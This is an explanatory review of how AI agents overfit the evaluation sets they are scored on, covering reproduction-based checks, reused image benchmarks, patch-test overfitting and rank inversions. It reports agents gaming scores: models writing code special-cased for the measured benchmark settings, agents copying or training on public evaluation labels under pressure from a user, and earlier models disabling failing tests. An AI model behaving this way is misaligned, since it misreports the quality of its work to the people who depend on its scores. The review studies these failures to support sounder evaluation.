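- classifying synthetic gene-expression data
- judging the sentiment of sentences
- classifying small images (CIFAR-10)
- classifying larger images into 1,000 categories (ImageNet)
- training an image-generating model
- predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer
- modelling the text of Wikipedia articles

An *explorer* agent edited a training script for up to several hundred rounds, seeing only each model's validation score. Whenever it set a new record, a second agent read its notes and code and summarized the strategy in at most 32 or 64 *tokens*, the words or word fragments that language models process. A fresh agent, the *reproducer*, then had to build the model from this summary and the training data, without access to the validation data or the explorer's code.

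The explorers set 41 records. With 32-token prompts, the reproducers matched 38 of them, with validation results no more than 5% worse in relative terms. They missed two ImageNet records and one on CIFAR-10, where the prompts left out too much detail. With 64-token prompts, they also matched 38. For one language model with about thirty non-default settings, 16 tokens were enough, but performance dropped sharply at eight.

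To test whether the reproducers succeeded only because they already knew how to train good models, the researchers gave some of them an empty prompt on six of the datasets. These reproducers performed about as well as the explorer's first attempt and never approached its later results, so the prompts given to the others carried useful information.

But the 5% tolerance means a reproducer could score about 4.7 points below a model with 94% accuracy and still count as a match, so a success doesn't rule out a few points of overfitting. The formal bound doesn't rule it out either, because its margin is about 20 points with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 32-token prompt and 5,000 validation cases. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that this bound is loose, because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely when the prompts use a much narrower technical shorthand. The bound also covers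 only the reproducer's model, not the explorer's. The close match between the explorers' own validation and held-out results, reported in Section 1, is stronger evidence against overfitting.

The researchers then repeated the searches with one-bit feedback, running each condition three times. On all eight datasets, these agents' held-out results were as good as or slightly better than those of agents that saw full scores. The researchers suggest that the agents were mostly choosing between clearly different strategies, so knowing which was better was enough.

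### When the agents tried to overfit

A test for overfitting is useful only if it detects overfitting when it occurs. In the deliberate test from Section 1, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Bertran and colleagues summarized each checkpoint's strategy in 128 tokens and gave the summary to a fresh reproducer that had no access to the validation data. They flagged a checkpoint if the reproducer's validation result was more than 5% worse than the explorer's.

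| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitted by more than 10% | 38 | 0 |
| Gap of 10% or less | 6 | 58 |

The method caught all 38 cases, with six false alarms among the other 64. But the 38 cases were easy to catch, because most of the agents had trained on the validation examples, and a reproducer without those examples can't do the same. The result is weaker evidence of whether the method would detect an agent that had gained two or three points by tuning its settings to a validation set it couldn't see.

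### What happened to benchmarks that people reused

The worry about adaptive reuse is older than AI agents. Researchers spent most of a decade tuning image classifiers on the same test images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test images, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and used them to retest models from across that period.

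Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. They divided the drop into three parts:

drop = effect of reusing the old test set + difference between the old and new kinds of image + chance in drawing the new images

The new CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets had 2,000 and 10,000 images, too many for chance to explain drops of this size. The models' ranking barely changed, and each point gained on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images. If reuse were the main cause of the drops, newer models should have lost more than older ones, because their designers had more opportunity to tune to the old images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest images they had collected for ImageNet, the models nearly regained their original scores.

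Competitions allow a cleaner comparison because organizers can divide a single dataset at random. On Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, participants see scores on a public part of the test data, and a private part decides the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared the two rankings in more than a hundred contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

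One exception was a contest to detect the Higgs boson, in which the team that led the public ranking finished eighth. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team said it had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) finds that public and private scores have generally moved together over time, although some contests had large discrepancies.

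Mania and colleagues offered one reason why reuse did so little damage: models tend to get the same images right and wrong. Among 66 ImageNet models, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6 in the formula for shared luck in Section 2. Even without this similarity, the union bound implies that about 257,000 models from a fixed list could be tested on ImageNet's 50,000 images with every score within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. Accounting for the similarity raises that number about fourfold.

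Blum and Hardt had suggested another reason, which is that researchers are in effect following the Ladder's rules when they use a test set only to check whether their latest model clearly beats the previous best.

### Two hundred rounds on one set

In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested an agent in longer searches. They had a small Qwen model revise a program that predicts forest type from map data. The model proposed up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds, and they used the same evaluation set every time to decide which to accept. Detailed feedback came from a separate set of 20,000 examples. They ran 30 searches at each of two evaluation-set sizes and measured the true gains on 50,000 held-out examples.

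Under the greedy rule from Section 2, the final program improved by about 7 points. Scores on the evaluation set overstated this gain by 0.43 points with 2,000 cases and by 0.15 with 10,000. But about 19% of the accepted changes at the smaller size, and 17% at the larger, had no effect or did slight harm on the held-out examples.

To prevent such mistakes, Sun and colleagues' own method, REUSE, returns only the decision about which change it accepted, if any. Before accepting a change, it requires evidence strong enough to allow for every history of decisions that could have led there. If p changes have been accepted by round t, with K proposals per round, the number of possible histories is:

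(ways to choose p of the t − 1 earlier rounds) × K^p

At the smaller size, REUSE accepted about three changes per search, compared with thirteen under the greedy rule. None of REUSE's changes failed on the held-out examples, and its final gain was practically the same as the greedy rule's.

As the number of histories grows, a change must bring a larger gain to be detected. With 2,000 cases, a 5% failure probability, and a change that alters the outcome on a tenth of the cases, their formula requires a true gain of about 2.7 points for reliable detection in the first round. In round 100, after three accepted changes, it requires about 6. REUSE could meet this requirement because a few large improvements accounted for most of the progress. A search that depends on many small improvements would probably stall. *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization*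 (2026) uses a similar count of histories for coding agents that reuse one validation set.

### Why small selection sets gave such different results

These errors are smaller than the gaps in Section 2, where 16 selection items produced gaps of 13 to 20 points and 256 items still left gaps of 1 to 5, mostly because the number of cases differs. Bertran and colleagues' main experiments used at least 5,000 validation cases. For a program with 70% accuracy, the standard deviation of the measured score is 11.5 points on 16 cases, 0.65 on 5,000 and 0.2 on 50,000. A version that scores two standard deviations too high by chance therefore gains 23 points on 16 cases and 1.3 on 5,000.

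The improvements available to the agents also differed. On the gene-expression data, the first model had a held-out accuracy of about 57%, and a later search with one-bit feedback reached a validation accuracy of about 75%. With 20,000 validation cases, the standard deviation of a measured accuracy due to chance is about 0.3 points, so luck could hardly have decided between models that far apart. In Hu and Tang's experiments with prompts, most rewrites after the first made the prompt worse, so a large share of the apparent improvements came from luck.

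A large validation set protects against lucky scores, but not against an agent that can see the data and copy the answers or write a program that recognizes the cases. In Bertran and colleagues' deliberate test, three of the tasks kept their full-sized validation sets, and the agents still trained on the validation data. Hu and Tang's models never saw the selection items, so their gaps came from choosing by noisy scores.

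Many searches for better harnesses combine the unfavourable conditions. They use a few dozen tasks, let the agent read full records of each attempt, and look for gains of a few points. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) reports that the prompt optimizer GEPA made strong gains on a first group of command-line tasks, but that these gains transferred weakly or negatively to new tasks. The good record of large image benchmarks is therefore little reassurance about a harness tuned on 45 tasks.

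### Benchmarks the model has already seen

These bounds all assume that the agent gets information about the cases only through the feedback. But a language model's training data may include a public benchmark and its answers. The model could then write programs that suit those cases before it receives any score, and limiting the feedback would not prevent this.

Bertran and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that this happened in their experiments. The explorers improved over many rounds instead of starting with their best model, and the reproducers did worse when the prompts were very short. For ImageNet, they also banned pretrained models, which might have learned from the validation images. They don't regard the question as settled.

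The small gaps between validation and held-out results don't rule out memorization either. For most of the datasets, the researchers made the two sets by splitting the same public evaluation data in half, so an agent that had memorized the benchmark would do better on both halves and the gap would stay small. The gene-expression data is the exception, because the researchers generated it themselves. For the public datasets, scoring the final models on cases collected after the language model's training ended would be a better check.

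## How do solutions become tailored to the cases they were scored on?

Suppose the pump agent finds eight faulty pumps that its program missed and adds their serial numbers to a list of pumps to flag. The program now scores four points higher every time the company runs it on the 200 logs, but no higher on the 2,000 locked logs, which come from other pumps. This is the *tailoring* described in Section 1.

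Unlike the lucky programs in Section 2, a tailored program contains something that explains its high score, although the cause can be hard to find. When scores vary from run to run, as speeds do, repeating the measurement helps distinguish tailoring from luck, because a tailored gain persists across runs and a lucky timing doesn't. The pump program gives the same verdicts every time, so repeating the run doesn't help, and someone has to look for the cause in the program.

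### Programs tuned to three settings

Gallego looked for such causes in programs that language models wrote for Apple's graphics processors. The tasks came from two suites. One, which Gallego (2026) had published in *Metal-Sci*, has ten scientific calculations, such as simulating waves or the motion of stars. The other has twelve calculations from cryptography.

Each task has a working but slow starting program, three settings that count towards the score, and a fourth that Gallego held out. A setting is a problem size plus parameters such as the number system for arithmetic. The program reads the setting when it runs, and the instructions require the program to work in general. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 worked on the tasks separately, mostly for 10 to 15 rounds.

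After each round, the model saw whether the program's output was correct at each of the three settings, how long the program took, and what fraction of the hardware's top speed it reached. The score was the geometric mean of the three fractions, or zero if any output was wrong. A new version replaced the old one only if it scored higher. The final program ran once at the held-out setting, after the search ended.

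Gallego counted a search as a win if the final program was at least 1.05 times as fast as the starting program on the three measured settings. Of 65 searches, 53 were wins. In 37 of these, the program was also correct and at least 1.05 times as fast on the held-out setting. The other 16, or 30% of the wins, failed to transfer. Ten of those programs were slower than the starting program on the held-out setting, two gave wrong results, and four ran at about the same speed.

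The table gives one example of each cause that Gallego identified, with speeds relative to the starting program.

| Cause | Failed wins | Example | Speed in the search | Held-out speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning for the measured settings only | 9 | Opus 4.7, verifying a sum | 8.14 | 0.90 |
| Error in code the search never ran | 2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, checking table lookups | 36.5 | Wrong result |
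| Special code for a disclosed held-out setting | 0 (4 passed) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, hashing | 10.4 | 15.7 |
| Method fitted to the data's statistics | 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, sorting points into buckets | 6.87 | 1.02 |
| No room to go faster | 2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, number-theoretic transform | 1.40 | 1.01 |

Timing noise can't explain the large gains. Gallego timed four of the starting programs eight times each, and the scores of three varied by less than 1%. The score of the fourth, the number-theoretic transform, varied by about 10%.

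### Fast code for the measured settings

One cryptographic task is a step in the sumcheck protocol, a way to verify a long sum without recalculating it. The program reads a number d, which was 2 at every setting scored during the search and 3 at the held-out one. In the fourth round, Opus 4.7 wrote a separate routine for d = 2, which it described as "the benchmark case". This routine needs only three multiplications per pair of inputs and no loop. Other values of d use a general routine, and improving that routine could not have raised the search score. The final program was 8.14 times as fast as the starting program in the search, but slower than it at the held-out setting, at 0.90 times its speed.

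The instructions prohibited writing the settings into the program as constants. Opus's program obeys this rule because it reads d at run time, but it then checks whether d equals 2.

A program can also favour the measured settings without checking for them. In another task, Opus rewrote a multiplication routine to use a small table of precomputed values, which left no suspicious branches for a reviewer to find. At the measured settings, each thread contained three copies of the routine, and the program ran 2.10 times as fast as the starting program. At the held-out setting, each thread needed fifteen copies, which overflowed the processor's fastest memory, and the program ran 0.34 times as fast as the starting program. Opus never mentioned the held-out setting in its reasoning over ten rounds.

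### Code that the search never ran

In the task of checking table lookups, the measured settings used one number system and the held-out setting used another. Gemini wrote code for both. The code for the first made the program 36.5 times as fast, but the code for the second contained a constant that was off by 5 in about 9 billion, which made the output wrong. No measured setting ran that code, so the mistake couldn't affect the score.

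GPT-5.5 used the correct constant in the same task, and its program was 46 times as fast in the search and 27.2 times as fast at the held-out setting. The error was therefore not necessary in the search, but the search didn't help Gemini find it.

The other wrong result came from a statistical sampling task in Gallego's *Metal-Sci*. Opus wrote specialized code for problems with 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, the three measured sizes, and sent every other size to the 32-dimension code. The held-out problem had 24 dimensions, so the program returned wrong samples. Gemini also wrote code specialized by dimension, but its program worked at 24 dimensions and ran 17.6 times as fast as the starting program.

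### Held-out settings named in the instructions

Three of the cryptographic task descriptions named the held-out setting by mistake. One of them, for a task to compute Keccak hashes (short fingerprints of data), gave the exact parameters of the held-out test, and Gemini wrote a branch that checks for those parameters and runs special code. The program passed the held-out test easily, but the test no longer measured how it would do at a setting that the description didn't give.

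Gallego found four such programs and kept them in the count of 37 successful transfers. Without them, 33 of the 53 wins transferred without relying on a disclosed setting.

To test the effect of the disclosure, Gallego ran new searches on the three tasks with each model, once with the original descriptions and once with the held-out details removed. Four of the nine final programs had special code for the held-out setting when the details were included, compared with only one when they were removed. In that program, GPT-5.5 had written and tuned code for several standard hash lengths, including the held-out one. Removing a detail from the instructions therefore doesn't prevent tailoring when the value can be guessed from published standards.

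The effect on the held-out results is less clear. Seven of nine programs passed with the details and eight of nine without them. Gallego points to a lattice-encryption task, where GPT-5.5's program had a held-out speed of 2.31 with the details and 0.68 without. But the other two models did better on that task without the details. Gemini went from 0.54 to 2.17, and Opus went from a wrong result to 2.29. All three models had also passed in the original searches, which used the same descriptions as the new searches with the details. With one search per condition, variation between searches could explain differences this large. The experiment is good evidence that disclosure leads models to write special code, but it tells us little about how often that code changes the verdict.

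### Methods fitted to the data

In the bucket task from Section 1, the held-out values are unevenly spread. Gemini's program gives each bucket to a single worker, which adds that bucket's points one at a time. With evenly spread values, each worker has about one point to add. In the held-out data, one bucket gets about 38% of the points, so the other workers have to wait for its worker to finish.

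Opus's program uses a list sized for the number of points expected from evenly spread data, with a slow fallback for when the list overflows. Its speed fell from 8.36 to 1.18, which counts as a successful transfer even though most of the gain was lost. Neither program checks which data it has received, but both rely on the values being evenly spread.

Averaging over settings can also hide slowdowns at some of them. The search kept Opus's program for a simulation of magnetism because it was faster on the smallest measured grid, even though it was about 4% slower than the starting program on the two larger ones. At the held-out size, which lies between those two, it was 6% slower.

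### Failures without tailoring, and gains that lasted

In two of the 16 failures, the solution had no room to show an improvement on the held-out data. In the search, Opus's program for simulating sound waves was 1.26 times as fast as the starting program, mostly because of a gain on a small grid. At the held-out size, both programs ran at 97% of the hardware's limit, so this failure should not be counted as overfitting.

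Most wins transferred, some almost completely. For a calculation on elliptic curves, Opus wrote a program that reads the curve's parameters at run time, so the same code works for any curve. It ran at 2.70 times the starting speed in the search and 2.71 times on a different curve. Other programs still passed with much smaller gains. On the table-lookup task, Opus's program dropped from 44 times the starting speed to 4.8 times. The 30% failure rate therefore doesn't reflect all of the overstatement in the search results.

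The rate is uncertain. A 95% interval would run from about 20% to 44% if the 53 wins were independent, and all of them come from one type of chip. A language model assigned the causes, and Gallego reviewed them. A second model, which wasn't given the first one's answers, chose the same cause in 15 of 21 cases. In several of the disagreements, the second model attributed slowdowns of a few percent to noise.

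Gallego also repeated three of Opus's searches on the cryptographic tasks. The new sumcheck program had no special code for d = 2, but it was again fast in the search (5.3) and slow at the held-out setting (0.89), this time because Opus had tuned the arithmetic for only one number system. The repeated multiplication search produced no win. The third search again produced a program that transferred well.

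### Why recognizing the cases is enough

Section 3 gave an upper limit on how far a score can be from the truth after a given amount of feedback. Gallego proves that a program that can recognize the cases it is scored on can come within a constant factor of that limit.

Suppose the pumps come from twelve equally common makers, and the format of a log reveals the maker. The score for each log is the probability that the program assigns to the correct verdict, and the average is 0.7. The agent can raise the score to 0.9 for one maker's pumps by letting it fall to 0.5 for another's, which leaves the average over all pumps at 0.7.

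A set of 48 logs has four from each maker on average, but by chance one maker might have six and another two. The agent puts the makers in pairs. For each pair, it submits a version of the program that favours the first maker over the second. If that version beats an even-handed program, the first maker has more logs in the set. After six comparisons, the agent builds a program that favours the more common maker in every pair. That program's true average is still exactly 0.7, but by the rate in Gallego's simulations it would score about 0.756 on the 48 logs.

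With m equally common kinds of case, N cases in the set and a shift of σ up or down, the guarantee is:

expected inflation ≥ (σ / 8) × √(m / N)

The simulated inflation was about 4.4 times larger than this minimum. The method uses m/2 comparisons, so the inflation grows at the worst-case rate from Section 3. The method works because the program can do better on the kinds of cases that are common in the set by doing worse on the kinds that are rare there. To do this, the program must be able to tell the kinds apart.

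The theorem doesn't predict how much a typical search will inflate a score, because it describes a deliberate strategy that the three models did not follow. But the graphics tasks made tailoring even easier than it is under the theorem's conditions. Every measured setting had d = 2, so a solution could neglect d = 3 without lowering its score, and the agent saw a separate result for each setting.

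Gallego also proves a partial converse. If the held-out setting is drawn from a huge range in which no single value is likely, code that checks for particular values can gain almost nothing. The proof doesn't cover methods fitted to the data's statistics, such as the bucket programs. Section 8 discusses how to choose held-out cases.

### Patches that pass the visible tests

Tailoring was a known problem in *automated program repair* before language models began writing patches. Repair tools look for a change that makes a faulty program pass its tests, and researchers used to judge the patched program by the same tests. Researchers now call a patch *plausible* if it passes the tests and *correct* if it does what the program's developers intended.

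In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) used one set of tests to build each patch and another to judge it. They ran two repair tools on 998 faulty versions of six small programs from an introductory programming course. GenProg combines and mutates random patches, while TrpAutoRepair tries random single edits. Each program had six to nine tests written by the instructor, and six to ten generated mainly by software to cover every branch of a correct solution.

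The tools' patches were unlikely to raise the share of independent tests that a program passed. For programs that already passed most tests, the tools broke as many tests as they fixed. Patches built with less thorough tests overfitted more. The students' own fixes overfitted too, even though the students had seen only how many tests their program passed. The tools did no worse than the students. The programs were tiny and written by beginners, so the results are weak evidence of how often patches fail in professional software.

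*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) studied patches that language models wrote for 449 real issues in Python projects. An open issue usually comes with a description but no test, so a model wrote both the patch and a test based on the description. The researchers then ran the project developers' tests, which the model had not seen. Of the 229 Claude 3.7 Sonnet patches that passed the model's test, 50 (21.8%) failed the developers' tests. With GPT-4o, the rate was 33.0%. Both models are old, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

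When a patch failed its test, the models could also revise the code or the test for up to 15 rounds. Of Claude's 220 failing patches, 22 then passed, but 14 of these failed the developers' tests. So many failed partly because these issues were harder, as the first patch had already failed on them. One of the other eight patches had passed the developers' tests before it was revised, and the revisions broke two other working patches, so the net gain was only five resolved issues.

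One issue in the web framework Django concerned how it displays stored data. The revised patch formatted the issue's example correctly and passed the model's test. The developers' tests included data that can't be converted to the standard format. Django should display such data in its original form, but the patch displayed a placeholder.

Hiding the test from the model and returning only pass or fail did not prevent overfitting. Under this setup, 18 of Claude's revised patches passed the test, but 13 of those failed the developers' tests. The researchers don't distinguish failures caused by weak patches from those caused by weak tests, and in the Django example the single test was clearly too narrow.

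Researchers disagree about how much test overfitting matters. *Exploring Generalizable Automated Program Repair with Large Language Models* (2025) counts a bug as fixed if a patch passes the tests, and cites an analysis that found overfitting less of a problem than people had assumed. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026), which covers Claude, DeepSeek and GPT-5 models, reports that overfitted patches are frequent and can escape checks based mainly on developers' tests. If so, even the 21.8% could be too low, because it counts only the failures that the developers' tests caught.

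### Agents under pressure to raise a score

Fitting a program to its cases is much easier than in the examples so far if the agent can read the answers. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing the Public Score*, studied agents that trained machine-learning models while a simulated user kept asking for a higher score. The agents had a file of evaluation cases with the correct labels, and the user reported the score on that file after each round. The researchers kept a second set of cases hidden.

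In a small test, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 predicted people's income from census data. The data had 600 training cases, 200 public cases with labels and 200 hidden ones. In all ten runs, the agent used the public labels to reach 100% accuracy on the public cases, while accuracy on the hidden cases stayed near 81%. GPT-5.4 first did this after 1.4 rounds on average and Opus after 3.6.

The main experiment had 34 tasks involving tables, text or images. Thirteen agents attempted each task three times, with up to 30 rounds per attempt. Chen and colleagues found that agents exploited the public labels in 403 of the 1,326 runs, or 30%. (The paper's conclusion gives 462, but its rates for each model family fit the lower figure.) Exploitation happened at least once on every task and with every agent except one Llama model.

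GPT models exploited the labels in 61% of runs, usually by copying them into the predictions. Claude models did so in 27%, more often by training on them. Agents that did better on the hidden cases tended to exploit the labels more (rank correlation 0.77 after five rounds). A language model classified the runs from the agents' code. It agreed with human reviewers 92% of the time on a sample, and most of its errors were failures to detect exploitation.

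The researchers then varied the user's tone in a smaller experiment with four agents and three tasks, so each tone had only twelve runs. With mild encouragement, the agents first exploited the labels in round 20 on average. With demands such as "Push harder and beat the current best now!!!", they did so in round 4 on average. With insults, the average was round 12, so more pressure did not always lead to earlier exploitation.

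Instructions had a larger effect. All twelve runs exploited the labels under the default wording, which told the agent that the file contained labels but did not forbid using them. When the researchers added that the labels belonged to a held-out test, nine runs still exploited them. When they explicitly prohibited using the labels for training, tuning or prediction, only one did. Although copying the answers does not produce a better model, some of the default behaviour may reflect an unclear task.

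### Tampering and intent

An agent can also raise its score by *tampering* with the grader, such as by editing the scoring code or disabling a failing test. Ahmed and colleagues mention earlier work in which reinforcement learning on coding tasks led models to disable tests instead of improving the code. Tampering makes the score false even for the cases that were scored, whereas a tailored solution's score is accurate for those cases but misleading about others.

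Tampering with the grader and tailoring a solution to its cases need different checks. If the company runs the solution on the same cases with a clean copy of the grader, a gain from tampering disappears but a gain from tailoring remains. The company can detect tailoring only by running the solution on other cases. By this test, copying the labels is an extreme form of tailoring, because the agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment left the grader alone and their predictions did match the public labels.

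Solutions can become tailored without any intention to cheat, whereas tampering usually requires an agent to act on the grader. GenProg and TrpAutoRepair made random edits without any information about the tests' purpose, but still produced tailored patches because they kept whatever passed. The language models sometimes wrote that their code was for the benchmark, as Opus did in the sumcheck task. In the multiplication task, however, nothing in Opus's reasoning suggests knowledge of what the held-out setting would require.

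This may be why instructions worked much better in one study than in the other. An agent can easily follow a rule against using a column of labels. The graphics tasks also had a rule that programs must work at any setting. Most of the failed programs technically obeyed it, since they gave correct results at the held-out setting, but they ran slowly there, and the models had no measurements at that setting to show this.

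## Why can the better solution on the training split be the worse one on held-out data?

If tailoring and luck added ten points to every program's score, the pump company would overestimate its program but still choose the best one. The image classifiers in Section 3 came close to this pattern, losing accuracy on new images but keeping almost the same ranking. The company chooses wrongly only if tailoring and luck raise a worse program's score more than a better one's.

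A *rank inversion* occurs when one solution does better than another on the training split but worse on the held-out set. For example, ten graphics programs in Section 4 beat their starting program in the search but were slower than it at the held-out setting.

### The condition for an inversion

From here on, A and B can be any two solutions, not only the starting and final versions of one search. The training score of a solution X has three parts:

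T(X) = M(X) + F(X) + E(X)

M(X) is X's true average score over all the cases it is meant for, F(X) is its advantage from tailoring, and E(X) is luck. The generalization gap is F(X) + E(X), apart from any luck in the held-out score.

Suppose B is truly better. A still leads on the training split if:

[F(A) + E(A)] − [F(B) + E(B)] > M(B) − M(A)

The left side is the difference between the two gaps, and the right side is B's true lead. If both gaps are 10 points, the left side is zero and B stays ahead on the training split. If A's gap is 10 points and B's is 7, A moves ahead there whenever B's true lead is less than 3 points.

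### Two programs, two points apart

Suppose program A classifies 70% of all pump logs correctly and program B 72%. They disagree on 15% of logs, with B alone right on 8.5% and A alone right on 6.5%. The other 85% can't affect which program scores higher, because both programs are right or both are wrong.

The difference measured on n logs has a standard deviation of about √(d / n) around the true difference, where d is the share of logs on which the programs disagree. This standard deviation is 2.7 points on 200 logs and 0.87 points on 2,000. A leads about 23% of the time on 200 logs and about 1% on 2,000, using a normal approximation that splits ties evenly.

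Similar programs are easier to rank. If A and B made independent errors, they would disagree on about 41% of logs, and A would score higher on a set of 200 logs about 33% of the time. Two versions can also differ on more tasks than their average scores suggest. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agents whose harnesses came from automated searches. All sixteen had gained some tasks and lost others, and one became 5.2 points more reliable despite losing ten tasks it had previously covered.

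Now suppose that all the training logs come from one plant, where engineers switch a pump to faster logging when they suspect a fault. Program A checks the logging rate, which gains it three points at this plant and nothing elsewhere. It now averages 73% on logs from this plant, against 72% for B. If the programs still disagree on 15% of logs, the chance that A leads becomes:

| | 200 training logs | 2,000 training logs |
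|---|---|---|
| No tailoring | 23% | 1% |
| Three points of tailoring in A | 64% | 88% |

More training cases correct an inversion caused by luck, but they reinforce one caused by tailoring if the extra cases share the feature that A exploits. Logs from other plants would reduce A's advantage. A larger set would also reduce it if A gained its three points from a list of six serial numbers, because six pumps account for 3 points in 200 logs but only 0.3 points in 2,000.

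These figures apply to two programs that the company picked before seeing any scores. If the company instead searches through many versions and picks the one with the best score, that version is more likely to be ahead by luck, because of the winner's curse described in Section 2.

Chance can also reverse the order of two solutions, so a reversal does not prove tailoring. If the company scored the untailored A and B on two separate sets of 200 logs, their order would differ between the sets about 36% of the time.

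### Counting reversed pairs

When there are more than two solutions, researchers usually summarize the agreement between two rankings with one of two coefficients. *Kendall's rank correlation* counts pairs. A pair is concordant if both rankings put it in the same order and discordant if they don't:

Kendall = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

*Spearman's rank correlation* is the ordinary correlation between the ranks. If there are n solutions without ties, and each one's rank changes by g places, it equals:

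Spearman = 1 − 6 × (sum of g²) / (n(n² − 1))

Kendall's and Spearman's rank correlation coefficients are both 1 for identical orders and −1 for exactly reversed ones. Suppose the five programs that rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on the training split rank 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 on the held-out set. Two of the ten pairs are discordant, so Kendall's coefficient is 0.6 and Spearman's is 0.8. Choosing the training leader would still miss the program that does best on the held-out set.

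Spearman's coefficient is usually further from zero than Kendall's, so a reader shouldn't compare one study's Spearman with another's Kendall. *Read and Ignore* (2026) reports both for ten language models, ranked in a plain test environment and again in four public-service scenarios. When the models were ranked by how often they produced something, Spearman's coefficient was 0.79 and Kendall's was 0.71. When they were ranked by how often they read the available records, the coefficients were 0.19 and 0.18. The order of the same models can therefore be similar in both settings on one measure but not on another.

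A correlation between scores can also be converted into the chance of an inversion. Assume that training and held-out scores follow a bivariate normal distribution with correlation r. For a random pair of solutions, the two differences in score, scaled to the same spread, can be written with two independent standard normal variables, U and V:

training difference = U

held-out difference = rU + √(1 − r²) × V

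Plot each pair as a point with coordinates U and V. The points are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The training difference changes sign across one line through the origin and the held-out difference across another, and the two lines cross at an angle of arccos(r). The differences have opposite signs in the two wedges between the lines, which take up 2 × arccos(r) of the full circle of 2π. So:

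chance that a random pair is discordant = arccos(r) / π

With r = 0.9, about 14% of pairs change order. With r = 0.5, one third do, and with no correlation, half.

The formula agrees well with results from *RehearsalBench* (2026), a test of whether language models can predict the effects of changing a company. The ranking of 12 models on this benchmark had a Spearman correlation of 0.92 with their ranking on real changes. For that correlation, the normal model predicts that about one pair in eight will change order, and 11% (one in nine) did.

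### Why the order is least reliable at the top

The company only needs to rank the few best programs correctly. The differences are smallest among these programs, so the correlation is lower. Statisticians call this effect *range restriction*.

Suppose the company keeps only the programs with the highest training scores. Among these finalists, the held-out score still rises with the training score at the same rate and scatters just as widely around that trend, but the training scores cover a narrower range. If u is the standard deviation of the finalists' training scores divided by that of the whole group, then:

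correlation among finalists = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

If the finalists are the top tenth of a normal distribution, their standard deviation is 0.41 times that of the whole group (u = 0.41). A correlation of 0.9 in the whole group then falls to 0.65 among the finalists, and a correlation of 0.5 falls to 0.23.

*When the Critic Falls Behind* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows the same pattern in a comparison of six methods of improving an agent, and the unimproved agent, on tasks from five fields. With a Qwen model, average scores on the search tasks and the held-out tasks have a Spearman correlation of 0.81. The unimproved agent came last and the paper's own method came first on both sets. Among the other five, the correlation is 0.46.

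One of the five, *Meta-Harness*, beat a method called AHE 60.7 to 60.1 on the search tasks but lost 46.5 to 49.2 on the held-out tasks. The reversal came entirely from knowledge work, where *Meta-Harness* scored 36.0 on held-out tasks and AHE scored 50.0. The two were nearly equal across the other four fields. With a second language model, GLM-4.7-Flash, the correlation among all seven was 0.96.

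Adjacent models on public leaderboards are also hard to tell apart. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) checked 394 claims that one model on a public leaderboard was better than the next one down. For 391 of them, the difference was too small to be statistically significant.

### When the mix of cases changes

The ranking can also reverse when each solution's performance on every type of case stays the same. Suppose the company has two types of pump, and 80% of the training logs come from centrifugal pumps. In the plant where it will use the program, half do.

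| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifugal pumps | 80% | 75% |
| Diaphragm pumps | 50% | 65% |
| Average, 80% centrifugal | 74% | 73% |
| Average, 50% centrifugal | 65% | 70% |

A leads by 5 points on centrifugal pumps and trails by 15 on diaphragm pumps, so it has the higher average only if more than three quarters of the logs come from centrifugal pumps. The condition for an inversion is met here too, because A's score falls by 9 points and B's by 3, and the difference of 6 exceeds B's true lead of 5. This can happen even if nothing in A is tailored to particular logs, because A is better on the type of pump that was more common in training.

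This kind of reversal requires each program to be better on at least one type. If B were better on both, it would have the higher average under any mix, as long as both programs faced the same one. If they face different mixes, the program that is better on both types can still have the lower average. For example, a program that beats A on both types, with scores of 82% and 55%, averages 68.5% on an even mix, less than A's 74% on the training mix. This is an instance of *Simpson's paradox*, in which a comparison that holds within every group reverses in the pooled data. Scoring both programs on the same cases prevents it, and listing the results by type lets the company calculate the average for whatever mix it expects.

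### Predictive validity

Agent benchmarks are useful to buyers and developers only if their rankings hold outside the benchmark. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui et al., 2026), a position paper from IBM researchers and collaborators, proposes *predictive validity* as the criterion for ranking agents. It defines this as the correlation between rankings on the benchmark's own cases and rankings on cases outside it.

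Their paper brings together fourteen projects that extended AssetOpsBench, a benchmark for agents that help maintain industrial equipment. The projects, which the paper describes as unpublished reports, measured qualities such as speed, cost and accuracy against their own baselines. They include no rank correlations, but some of their results reversed between tasks. In one project, a forecasting model called Chronos was 12.8 times faster at forecasting than the model it replaced but 81 times slower at fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a model to new data.

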